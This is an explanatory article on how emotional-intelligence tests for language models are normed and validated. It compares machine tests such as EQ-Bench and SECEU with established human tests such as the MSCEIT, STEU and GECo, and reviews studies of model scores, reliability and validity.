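# Validating a machine emotional-intelligence test against human norms and established psychometric tests

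## What emotional-intelligence tests measure and how their scores are read

Emotional intelligence is skill at recognising emotions, understanding their causes and effects, and managing them in oneself and in other people. Psychologists have tested people for it since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have begun testing large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some use tests that psychologists developed and validated on people (established tests), while others write new tests for the models (machine tests). A few machine tests have an IQ-like scale, on which 100 is the average human score.

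*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) introduced a machine test whose scores are not scaled to human results. The model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. A score of 0 corresponds to random answering and 100 to perfect agreement with the reference answers that Paech chose. Paech lacked the resources to test a group of people, but suggested that someone might do so later, because a scale with the human mean at 100 would be intuitive to readers, as IQ is. Paech also proposed giving the standard human tests to several language models, with the help of accredited assessors. If the models' results correlated with their EQ-Bench scores, that would suggest that EQ-Bench measures something similar.

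These two proposals would settle different questions. A human norm, meaning the distribution of scores in a defined group of people, would let a reader place a model's score among human scores, whatever the test measures. A correlation with an established test is evidence about what the test measures, and researchers could compute it without anyone taking EQ-Bench. If someone normed an arithmetic test on thousands of people and labelled it "emotional intelligence", the norm would still be good, but readers could not tell from it that the label was wrong.

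### Ability, trait and the four branches

Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who launched the research field in 1990, defined emotional intelligence as the ability to monitor one's own and others' feelings, tell them apart, and use that information to guide thought and action. In 1997 they divided it into four branches. Perceiving is reading emotion in a face, a picture or a posture. Using (or "facilitating thought") is drawing on emotion to help thinking, for instance by knowing which mood suits which task. Understanding is knowing what causes emotions, how they blend, and how one changes into another. Managing is regulating one's own or someone else's emotions to achieve a goal.

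A second tradition treats emotional intelligence as a matter of personality, and asks people to describe themselves. In their review of the field, O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, draw the line by method of measurement. Ability tests set problems with better and worse answers, and so measure people at their best. Trait questionnaires collect self-ratings, and so measure what people think they typically do. (Some commercial questionnaires add social skills and other competencies, and go by the name "mixed".)

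People's scores on ability tests hardly correlate with their ratings of their own emotional skills. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, gave 3,000 adults an ability test and then had them rate their own emotional skills on 28 statements. The correlation was −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Multi-Health Systems (MHS), which publishes that test, also sells a self-report inventory, the EQ-i 2.0. According to MHS's *Standardization, Reliability, and Validity Tables*, total scores on the inventory correlate between −0.10 and 0.18 with the eight tasks of the original MSCEIT. A claim that a model has high emotional intelligence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of test was used.

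For people, O'Connor and colleagues recommend starting with a trait questionnaire in most cases. Such questionnaires tend to be more reliable and to predict everyday behaviour better, though a test-taker with a motive can fake them easily. The advice does not apply to machines, because a model that rates itself highly at reading other people has not shown that it can do so. Paech lists self-rating among the features that make human tests unsuitable for language models.

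Testing through text further limits which parts of ability emotional intelligence can be measured. Paech chose the understanding branch because it best suits a text-only model. Perceiving emotions is largely non-verbal, and such a model cannot see a face. Parts of the using branch depend on graphic scales or on how an emotion feels in the body. Managing can be tested in words, by describing a predicament and listing possible responses, but this measures knowledge of good management, and choosing a calming reply from a list is easier than calming someone down. These limits come partly from the tests rather than the machines. Paech noted that models that also accept images had already shown some ability in several branches by 2023.

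### The established tests

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT, which covers all four branches. The original has 141 items. *Emotion Regulation Ability and Resilience in a Sample of Adolescents* reproduces one in which Debbie has come back from vacation feeling peaceful and content, and the test-taker rates how well actions such as listing the chores waiting at home would preserve her mood. The second edition, the MSCEIT 2, appeared in 2025 with 83 scored items of twelve types. The sample item in MHS's *Change How They Read the Room* (2025) is a video of a person's face with surprise, frustration, anticipation and fear as the options, so a text-only model could not attempt it.

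The other ability tests used on models were mostly text-based originally. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) describes four of them.

The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) consists of very short situations. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief. A third of the items describe only an abstract situation, such as an unwanted state of affairs coming to an end.

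Its companion, the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), tests knowledge of what to do in emotional situations. In one item, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly. The options are to see his friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. Making an effort to talk to people was the choice of 83% of the experts who supplied the answer key.

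The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has longer vignettes, 100 to 140 words each, that describe two emotions mixing or following one another. In one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She feels like singing and dancing, her heart speeds up when the singer starts her favourite song, and she wishes the moment would last. The test-taker picks the best-fitting pair of words from closely related choices such as "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and pride".

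The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) is set in the workplace. One of its four subtests covers recognising emotion from non-verbal cues; Schlegel and colleagues used the two on regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's. In one regulation item, you have finished an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. You choose two of four thoughts. Choosing both accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and remembering the client's praise earns full credit, while blaming yourself and blaming the boss earn none. Because the item is about "you", a person answers it partly by self-report, and it is unclear what a model is reporting.

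In the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), test-takers write freely about how characters in short scenes would feel, and a trained scorer judges the complexity of their answers. The Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue) is a self-report test with 153 statements, or 30 in the short form. *Validity evidence for the Hamburg multiple mini-interview* gives the example "I can deal effectively with people," which respondents rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

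A human average on any of these tests is the average of some particular people, and for several tests they were not very many:

| Test | Branch | Scored items | People who supplied the comparison scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT 2 | All four | 83 | 3,000 adults in the US and Canada |
| STEU | Understanding | 42 | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| STEM | Managing | 44 | 112 of the same undergraduates |
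| GEMOK-Blends | Understanding | 20 | 180 English-speaking online workers |
| GECo, two subtests | Managing | 28 and 20 | Undergraduates and university staff, average age 22 |

### What accreditation involves

Paech's second proposal mentions accredited assessors. Accreditation applies to the person who buys and administers a test. MHS sorts its products by the qualifications a buyer needs. Level A requires none. Level B requires graduate courses in tests and measurement, or equivalent documented training, and Level C adds an advanced degree in a profession such as psychology. The MSCEIT 2 is a Level B product. MHS also advertises a certification course on its *MSCEIT® 2* page, taught partly online and partly in class. Trainees take the test, get feedback from an experienced coach, and receive the manual and an account for use with clients.

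Licensing also keeps the MSCEIT 2's items out of public view. Mayer and colleagues withheld their raw data for test security and refer requests to the publisher. The full STEU and STEM, by contrast, are available in an online supplement, *Items from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU)*, which gives the experts' ratings next to every STEM option. Web text used to train a model may therefore include the answers. That is less likely with the MSCEIT 2, although sending its items to a company's model reduces that protection.

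MHS's published policy does not make clear whether the company would agree to such a use. In a statement last updated in June 2026, MHS (2026) says that it does not use generative AI to deliver or score its assessments, and does not train generative models on customers' assessment data without disclosure and permission. The statement covers the company's own conduct, and neither permits nor forbids customers to give the test to a language model.

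An accredited assessor would add little to a model's MSCEIT 2 score, because the publisher's software scores the answers automatically. The training teaches assessors to choose the test sensibly and explain the results to a human client. The LEAS, however, needs a scorer to interpret what the test-taker wrote. For most of the other tests, accreditation gives a researcher little beyond access.

Assessor training also cannot fix flaws in the test itself. The original MSCEIT was already the most widely used ability test when Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) examined the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians item by item in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* They used item response theory, a family of models that estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each person on the same scale. The items were too easy to challenge people with high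 ability, so the test was best at distinguishing between people with low ability. On most items, the answer that experts had marked as most correct was not the one that the most able respondents were most likely to give.

The second edition was meant to improve on the first, and Mayer and colleagues report respectable evidence for it, but they wrote the test or work for its publisher. Independent reviews usually appear in the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, a long-running series of test reviews, but the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test Second Edition* listing still gives them as pending.

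### From a raw score to a scale with 100 in the middle

Suppose that a person has taken the MSCEIT 2 and earned 117 points. Is that good? The number alone gives no clue. A standard score re-expresses it relative to a norm group:

standard score = 100 + 15 × (score − mean) / SD

The mean is the norm group's average raw score, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores spread around that average. The values 100 and 15 are a convention familiar from IQ tests. In the sample of 3,000, Mayer and colleagues found a mean of 95.85 and a standard deviation of 21.13. Our test-taker is 21.15 points above the mean, almost exactly one standard deviation, so the formula gives 100 + 15 × 1.00, or 115. If scores followed a bell curve, about 84% of people would score below that. The percentage is approximate because the actual scores lean somewhat towards the high end.

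By the same conversion, full credit on all 83 items (166 raw points) gives a score of about 150, and no test-taker can score higher, however able. The highest raw score in the sample was 143, which converts to about 133.

Everything in the formula except the individual's own score comes from the norm group, so the same person's result changes with the test and the norm group. Mayer and colleagues had 221 people take both editions of the MSCEIT about two weeks apart. They averaged 104 on the old edition and 114 on the new one, each relative to its own norm. A real gain in emotional intelligence over two weeks is not a plausible explanation for the difference. A ten-point difference between two models' scores on two different tests could likewise come from the tests or their norms rather than from the models.

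The formula gives a result for any test-taker's raw score, including a model's, so the result alone cannot show that comparing the model with human norms is meaningful.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores, either across the items of a test or across repeated sittings. Psychologists often report consistency across items as coefficient alpha, which approaches 1 when people who do well on some items tend to do well on the rest. Alpha is 0.88 for the MSCEIT 2 as a whole, which is good, and between 0.70 and 0.75 for three of the branches. It is only 0.56 for the using branch, which the second edition calls "connecting emotions", and Mayer and colleagues warn against reading much into an individual's score on that branch.

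Low reliability means a wide margin of error, and that margin can vary along the scale. At a standard score of 85 on the MSCEIT 2, the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. At 130 it is 14.7 points, so a person's true level could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 145. Mayer and colleagues had tried to make the precision more even because critics of the first edition had complained about the same problem. The problem matters more for machines than for most people, since any model that scores far above the human average will score in the range where the test is least precise.

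For a model, the closest equivalent to a second sitting is another run of the test. Schlegel and colleagues gave each of their models every test ten times, in separate conversations. Stable answers across runs are reassuring, but they don't measure alpha, which depends on how test-takers differ from one another. The alpha of 0.88 comes from a particular group of North American adults, so it would need to be calculated separately for a group of language models.

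A test can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct, the unobserved quality that the test's makers set out to measure. No single number establishes it, so researchers look at what the items contain, whether people solve them in the intended way, how the items group statistically, and how scores correlate with those on other tests.

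A test should correlate with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). The two editions of the MSCEIT correlate at 0.69 after correction for measurement error and the sample's narrow range of ability, which is decent convergence for tests that share virtually no items. Correlations for the separate branches vary widely: 0.93 for understanding, 0.61 for managing and 0.29 for using.

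The tests are even worse at distinguishing between the branches. Scores on the new managing section correlate at 0.87 with scores on the old understanding section, but at only 0.61 with scores on the old managing section. At least as these tests measure them, understanding and managing are close to being one ability in people. This doesn't by itself justify machine tests that cover only understanding, because a correlation among people is no evidence that the two abilities also go together in language models.

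Discriminant validity is harder to establish against general intelligence. Mayer and colleagues regard emotional intelligence as one of several broad intelligences, alongside verbal and spatial ability, so they expect it to correlate at around 0.60 with the others. O'Connor and colleagues report that many theorists conclude from the overlap with IQ that ability emotional intelligence is nothing more than intelligence. Researchers have not agreed on how high a correlation is too high, and after three decades they still dispute whether the two are distinct in people.

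Among language models the overlap looks larger. Paech found a correlation of 0.97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, EQ-Bench and the MSCEIT could correlate strongly across models for reasons that have little to do with emotion. Interpreting Paech's proposed check would therefore also require measuring how strongly each test correlates, across the same models, with a test that has no emotional content.

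## The view that a machine's test needs its own human norm

A raw score on a new test is hard to interpret until people have taken the test too. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short dialogues in which a speaker conceals an emotion. In one, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and ends the argument by offering to stay out of their way. The models had to pick the hidden emotion from a list of 62, and earned credit only for matching the experts' label exactly. In English, the best model got 38% of these items right. Lv and colleagues call hidden emotion a bottleneck for every model they tested, but their results include no human scores. If most adults would get 90%, the models have a serious weakness, but if most would also get about 38%, the items are very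 hard or the labels are debatable.

Giving the same items to people would settle the matter. In *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for their own test, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). Paech later published EQ-Bench without a human norm.

### Why write a new test and find new people?

Psychologists already had tests with human results, so a new one needs justification. Wang and colleagues considered theory-of-mind tasks, which measure whether someone can work out what another person believes or intends. Researchers had already used these on language models, and GPT-4 had scored 100% when its prompt included worked examples. Most adults also find the tasks easy. The tasks are therefore useful for detecting conditions such as autism, but they rank ordinary adults too poorly to give a useful human scale.

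*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) criticizes researchers for giving models the short TEIQue, a trait questionnaire, because many of its statements are in the first person and assume the test-taker has feelings and a stable self. It also faults the STEU for testing only whether the test-taker can name the right emotion, and for relying on Western conventions about when to show emotion. SECEU avoids first-person statements, but it still tests how well the test-taker judges emotions in short written scenes.

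A researcher could also skip the new sample and borrow human averages from older studies. Schlegel and colleagues did this when they compared their models' 81% accuracy with a human average of 56% from the studies that first validated each test. This saves a lot of work, but the people and the models may have faced different instructions and formats. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on general intelligence, proposes a stricter standard in which people and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and each system's result is the percentage of that sample it outperforms. The paper lists social cognition among the areas where good tests are scarcest.

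Ranking models against each other costs less than comparing them with people, but Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that a population of models is a volatile reference point because AI progresses so quickly. A model that was well above the average of its contemporaries in 2023 would be far below the average of today's models without having changed, though its position among a fixed group of people would stay the same.

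Researchers can also compare people and models item by item, but only if both take identical items. They can then check whether a model that reaches a human score makes mistakes on the same items as people. An average from an old study doesn't allow that. Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison.

### Forty scenarios with ten points each

The team, from Tsinghua University and Renmin University in China, chose the understanding branch of emotional intelligence. They reasoned that a language model has no feelings of its own, so it has to rely on understanding the social situation.

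SECEU has 40 scenarios set at school, in the family or among acquaintances, each with a twist meant to produce mixed feelings. In one, a student leaves a mathematics competition feeling that he underperformed, then learns that he finished in the top ten. The test-taker divides ten points among surprise, joy, puzzlement and pride according to how strongly the student would feel each. One possible answer gives three points each to surprise, joy and pride, and one to puzzlement.

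Wang and colleagues gave the test to 541 university students in China, 339 women and 202 men, with an average age of 22. They encouraged the students to answer according to their own understanding of each scenario. The correct answer for each emotion in each scenario was the average of the students' answers. This method, called consensus scoring, assumes that a group collectively knows more about emotion than most of its members do.

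In another item, a girl's model airplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and she finds a part that she could improve. The students' averages were 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. A test-taker's result on an item is the Euclidean distance between their four numbers and these averages:

distance = √[(a₁ − k₁)² + (a₂ − k₂)² + (a₃ − k₃)² + (a₄ − k₄)²]

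Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's answers and k₁ to k₄ are the key. Someone who answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 is 0.76 away from the key, while someone who puts all ten points on frustration is 9.82 away. The raw score is the average distance over the 40 items, so lower is better. The students' raw scores ranged from 1.40 to 6.29, with a mean of 2.79 and a standard deviation of 0.822.

### How GPT-4 got 117

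Because a small distance is a good result, the usual formula for a standard score needs its subtraction reversed:

standard score = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − distance) / 0.822

GPT-4's average distance was 1.89, which is 0.90, or 1.095 standard deviations, better than the students' mean. The formula gives 100 + 15 × 1.095 = 116.4. Wang and colleagues report 117, and rounding in the published figures could explain the difference. They also report that GPT-4 did better than 89% of the students.

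On a bell curve, a score of 116.4 would beat about 86% of people, so the two percentages are close. The curve is less accurate further down the scale. Babbage, an older OpenAI model, scored exactly 100 but beat only 44% of the students. A few students whose answers were very far from the key lowered the mean, so more than half of the group scored above it. The formula shifts and stretches the scale without changing the shape of the distribution, so the percentage of students beaten is safer to quote than the score.

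By the same formula, the best student scored about 125, noticeably higher than GPT-4, and the worst scored about 36. An answer sheet identical to the key would get the maximum score of about 151.

Wang and colleagues gave the test to 18 models. Three could not complete it even with help. Of the other 15, nine scored above 100. Only GPT-4 scored in the researchers' "expert" band (above 115), and only Koala, a small open model, scored in their "poor" band (below 85), with 83.

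The models and the students did not take the test under quite the same conditions. The researchers gave the models an English version because most of them had learned mainly from English text. They also tried several wordings of the question and generally kept each model's best result, to see how close it could come to human performance under ideal conditions. They did not tailor the instructions to each student in this way. The wording greatly affected some models' scores. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 104 when asked directly and 114 after seeing two worked examples, while GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 94 to 105. GPT-4's score of 117, however, came from the direct question.

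The researchers also had to repair some answers before scoring them. When a model's four numbers did not add up to ten, they rescaled the numbers, and when some were negative, they first raised all four equally until the lowest was zero. For example, −4, −2, −2 and 2 became 0, 2, 2 and 6. These rules are reasonable for scoring a weak model, but a low score may then reflect trouble with the format as much as trouble with emotions.

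### The evidence that SECEU measures understanding

Coefficient alpha, which measures consistency across items, was 0.94, higher than the MSCEIT 2's. No item was so easy or so hard that nearly everyone got the same result. Men and women did about equally well.

To check validity, Wang and colleagues recruited three experts: a human resources professional with over 20 years of experience, a specialist in psychological testing, and an associate professor of psychology. Each did better than at least 73% of the students, and their averaged result beat 99%. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the students' average is a sound answer key.

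The 99% result is modest support. The researchers chose the three experts for their reputed emotional intelligence and don't report measuring it. They also don't say whether they averaged the experts' scores or their answers. If they averaged the answers, part of the 99% comes from the averaging, which cancels out individual quirks and so brings almost any group closer to a key that is also an average. A correlation between SECEU and an established test such as the MSCEIT would have been stronger evidence, but they don't report one.

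The high alpha also has more than one possible explanation, because students may be consistent in how they spread their points rather than in how well they understand emotions. A student who habitually puts all ten points on one emotion will be far from the key on nearly every item, while one who habitually spreads them out will be fairly close. Giving 2.5 points to every emotion takes no understanding, yet on the airplane item that answer is 1.69 from the key, well below the average student's distance of 2.79 for the whole test.

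### Do models find the same items hard?

Two test-takers can reach the same score in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether the models made errors on the same items as people. If so, they argued, the models might be working out emotions as people do.

The researchers listed each student's 40 distances, one per item, and correlated the list with the average list of all the other students. A high correlation means that the student did well and badly on the same items as the others. The correlations averaged 0.199, with a standard deviation of 0.166. The researchers then correlated each model's list with the students' average list. They classed a model as using a qualitatively different mechanism if its correlation was more than one standard deviation below the student mean, which put the cutoff at about 0.03.

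| Model | Standard score | Students it outscored | Similarity to the human pattern | Students with lower similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 117 | 89% | 0.28 | 67% |
| text-davinci-003 | 114 | 83% | 0.31 | 73% |
| Claude | 106 | 61% | 0.11 | 28% |
| Vicuna | 105 | 59% | −0.02 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 103 | 52% | 0.04 | 17% |
| Babbage | 100 | 44% | −0.12 | 4% |
| DaVinci | 87 | 18% | 0.41 | 91% |
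| Koala | 83 | 13% | 0.43 | 93% |

Koala had the lowest score of any model, but its pattern of errors was the most like people's. Wang and colleagues concluded that it may represent emotions as people do, but less accurately. Vicuna, Babbage and two other models fell below the cut-off, and the researchers concluded that they probably reached their scores differently from people. They described GPT-4's similarity to people as high, and suggested that a new architecture or new training methods might have increased it.

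The idea behind this analysis is good, but the data are too weak to support conclusions about mechanisms. GPT-4's correlation of 0.28 was not statistically significant. With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.03 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to higher than Koala's. The students also barely resembled one another. A typical student's correlation with the group's pattern was 0.199, which means the pattern accounts for about 4% of the variation in that student's distances. Alpaca, one of the models below the cut-off, had a similarity of 0.03, and 15% of the students were even lower, so by the same rule those students would not be using the human mechanism.

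The pattern also changed with the prompt. DaVinci's similarity was 0.41 when the researchers showed it two worked examples. When they also told it to think step by step, its similarity dropped to 0.00, while its score fell only from 87 to 82. For text-davinci-003, similarity rose from −0.11 with the direct question to 0.31 with worked examples. A figure that changes this much with the prompt seems unlikely to identify how a model understands emotions.

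*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, has since compared models and people item by item, using firmer human data. It converted 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format and ran them on 50 models, ten times each. Emotion attribution is one of many topics, which also include physical reasoning and moral judgment. The project compared a model's average answers with people's average answers, rather than one person with the group. People's averages were very stable in the text experiments, with an R² of 0.93 between two halves of the sample, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best model reached an R² of 0.59 with people's averages.

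Wu and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while SECEU's analysis correlated the sizes of the errors. The two measures can disagree, because a model could match people's answers closely while its small remaining errors followed an unusual pattern. Still, the CogGym result is the better evidence that models' judgments diverge from people's. It also shows that larger and newer models come closer to human answers, though they have improved more slowly at this than at mathematics and coding.

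### Human comparisons since SECEU

Once a norm exists, later researchers can use it without testing more people. *DialogueLLM* (2023) applied SECEU's formula to 12 models, including one that its developers had tuned to recognise emotions in conversation. That model scored 109, compared with 117 for GPT-4. The drawback is that every such score is still relative to the same 541 students.

*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, still describes SECEU as a standard instrument. It also notes that EQ-Bench replaced the crowd's averages with chosen reference answers and dropped the fixed total of ten points. Wang and colleagues had promised to keep adding results online, but in January 2026 their project page still listed only the models from the original study. The page also links to the test data, and the researchers published the items with the answer key,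 so the answers may have been in newer models' training data, as with the STEU and STEM. Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private for this reason.

Recent machine tests have included people, though far fewer of them. *HEART* (2026) put people and 16 models through the same 300 emotional-support dialogues. Three people from a pool of 12 replied to each dialogue, and judges then compared replies in pairs. The best human finished ninth in the resulting ranking, and a model from Hippocratic AI, where some of the researchers work, finished second. The test compares particular replies directly, but it does not provide a norm, because the scores of 12 people are too few to show how ability is spread across a population.

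The human sample in *AttuneBench* (2026) is even smaller. Three annotators read seven conversations and predicted how the original participants had described them, while the models did the same for all 200. All three annotators named the participants' emotions better than the best model, scoring 0.17 to 0.19 against 0.14 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions. In identifying what the participants wanted from the conversation, the annotators scored between 0.07 and 0.19, and the best model scored 0.71. The researchers rightly present the exercise as a pilot, since the gaps could come from the particular annotators or conversations.

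Large samples are easier to get when a test has been online for years. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) standardised models' personality scores against people's, using a public dataset of just over a million response records. Those records came from a self-report questionnaire and existed before anyone considered giving it to a machine. The developers of a new ability test have to recruit and pay their own participants.

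Romero and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to extend a narrow sample. They give a language model a description of one group of people and that group's results on a test item, then have it estimate how the world's population would do on the same item. So far they have tried this on reasoning and school tests such as PISA, and they report small errors when they check the estimates against groups with known results. The method might turn SECEU's norm for Chinese students into an estimated norm for adults worldwide. But that norm would depend partly on a language model's estimates of how people perform, which makes it an awkward basis for judging how well language models understand people.

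## The view that machines should sit the tests already validated on people

Wang and colleagues had to recruit 541 students to tell whether GPT-4 was above or below average. Other researchers skip that step by using tests such as the MSCEIT and the STEU. Psychologists have already given these tests to large groups of people and published the results, so researchers need only the items, the answer key and the model to compare a model with people. *EmoBench* (2024), which introduces its own machine test, names the MSCEIT, the STEU and the STEM as the ability tests that researchers use most.

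Using a test already validated on people can save researchers from recruiting a large norm group, as it did in two studies. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a Russian sample of 3,827 people, about seven times as many as in SECEU's norm group. *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with 750 French people aged 17 to 84.

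One better argument than cost is that psychologists wrote most of these tests before language models could take them, so nobody chose the items to make models look good or bad. The tests also come with some evidence about what their scores mean in people, which a new machine test lacks. For example, Schlegel and colleagues cite evidence that people who know more about emotions and how to regulate them come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work.

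Vzorin and colleagues add that engineers usually test a system on the job they built it for, such as recognising emotions in photographs of faces. A language model, however, picks up many abilities from its training text without anyone designing them. Vzorin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study it much as they would a living creature, with experiments and tests, starting with the tests that already exist for people.

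Schlegel and colleagues make the more limited claim that accurate reasoning about emotions is a prerequisite for a chatbot that works in healthcare, education or customer service. On this argument, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks something it needs, whereas passing meets only one of several requirements.

### Six models on five tests

Schlegel and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. In December 2024 and January 2025 they gave six models the STEM, the STEU, GEMOK-Blends and the two GECo subtests on regulation and management. The models received the original instructions and took each test ten times. Their overall lead over people, 81% to 56%, breaks down by test as follows:

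| Test | Average of the six models | Lowest and highest model | Human average | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78% | 75–83% | 52% | 25% |
| STEU | 78% | 72–85% | 60% | 20% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85% | 80–90% | 67% | 20% |
| GECo, regulation | 86% | 78–92% | 56% | 50% |
| GECo, management | 75% | 67–85% | 45% | 20% |

Every model beat the human average on every test. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall, at 84% each, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 76%. No model came first on all five tests. ChatGPT-o1 led on the STEU, for example, but scored 74% on the management subtest, where the older ChatGPT-4 scored 82%.

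The management subtest helps check whether chatbots do well by always choosing the nicest answer. In one item, a colleague in tears tells you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You can listen until he calms down and risk being late, cancel the meeting and take him for coffee, put him off until another day, bring him along to plan the handover with your supervisor, or cancel the meeting and start on the handover at once. The options in each item represent five ways of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. By design, each is correct in exactly four of the 20 items. A model that always accommodated the other person would therefore score 20%, whereas the six models averaged 75%.

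The regulation result is harder to interpret. Each helpful thought earns half a point, so picking at random earns 50% on average, and the human average was only 56%. Students and university staff can probably tell helpful thoughts from harmful ones better than that. But people answer these items partly by reporting what they would think themselves, and many probably admit that they would blame themselves or their boss. A model that picks the most sensible thoughts is then being compared with people who were partly describing their own reactions. This does not explain the overall gap, because without the regulation subtest the models average 79% and people still average 56%.

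The models might have remembered the answers, since the items of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online. Copyright protects at least the GECo's regulation items. If leaked answers explained the results, the models' lead should be larger on the three public tests, but it was 18 to 26 percentage points on those and 30 on each of the GECo subtests. This check is rough, because the tests differ in other ways and copyrighted text can still end up in training data, but it gives no sign that memorization explains most of the models' lead.

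Schlegel and colleagues also compared item difficulty for people and models. Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers among the models. With that many items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.60, so this result is much firmer than the corresponding one for GPT-4 on SECEU's 40 items. They suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. A simpler explanation that would produce the same correlation is that some items have an obvious answer while others have two defensible ones, and any competent reader will do better on the obvious ones.

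The six models also tended to get the same items right, with an agreement coefficient of 0.88 out of 1. Their results are therefore closer to one finding repeated six times than to six separate findings. Schlegel and colleagues had planned to test only ChatGPT-4, once per test, but later added the other models and the repeated runs. These additions show that the result does not depend on one product or one lucky run.

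### Tests written by ChatGPT-4

A model might choose the right option with little knowledge of emotions, for instance because the wrong options are badly written. Schlegel and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4 write new tests, which they considered a more rigorous task. Continuing the conversations from its first attempt at each test, they gave it the correct answers to the items it had missed and asked for new items with an answer key. They revised their instructions until the new items had the right format. For the STEM and the STEU, they asked for only 18 and 19 items, to match the short versions of those tests.

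To check for copying, the researchers first had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). Of the 105 new scenarios, 12% scored 5 or higher against at least one original. In one of these, Karen feels lonely after her favourite coworker moves to another branch. In the original, Wai-Hin and Connie have shared an office for years and lose contact when Wai-Hin changes jobs. The plots are close, but the new item is more than a rewording. The other 88% of the new scenarios were rated less similar to the originals.

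Another 467 people, all native English speakers in the UK or the US, then each took one original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it in random order. They did not know that a machine had written one of them. They also rated the items for clarity and realism, sorted the scenarios into piles of similar ones, and took a vocabulary test and a second emotional-intelligence test.

The researchers wanted to know whether the two versions were equivalent, which is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference. A small study can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a limit chosen in advance. For the average scores, that limit was a fifth of a standard deviation.

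Difficulty was the only property that passed. People got 62% of the original items right and 63% of the new ones. The separate tests look much less alike:

| Test | Human score, original | Human score, ChatGPT-4's version | Alpha, original | Alpha, ChatGPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short version | 69% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| STEU, short version | 63% | 62% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
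| GECo, regulation | 54% | 65% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| GECo, management | 54% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.43 |

ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was far too easy, and its version of the GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original. These errors happened to cancel out in the average, so the five tests have "equivalent difficulty" as a group even though most of them don't individually. Only the new STEU was about as hard as the original, and it had an alpha of 0.11, which means that doing well on one item barely predicts how a person will do on the rest.

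The remaining differences were small, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for any of them. Participants rated the new items slightly more realistic than the originals, at 80.8 out of 100 against 79.6. The new items were also less varied, since people sorted them into 6.4 piles on average and the originals into 6.9. The new tests correlated slightly less with the vocabulary test and with the second emotional-intelligence test. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, makes a stronger claim than their paper supports, describing the new tests as equally clear and realistic, with similar difficulty, reliability and validity.

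Still, the exercise shows that ChatGPT-4 could do more than recognise a good answer. People's answers matched its key 93% of the time on the new STEM, so the key for that test was close to their views of sensible behaviour. The 47% match on GEMOK-Blends is ambiguous, because people may have missed the right answer or ChatGPT-4 may have keyed the wrong one.

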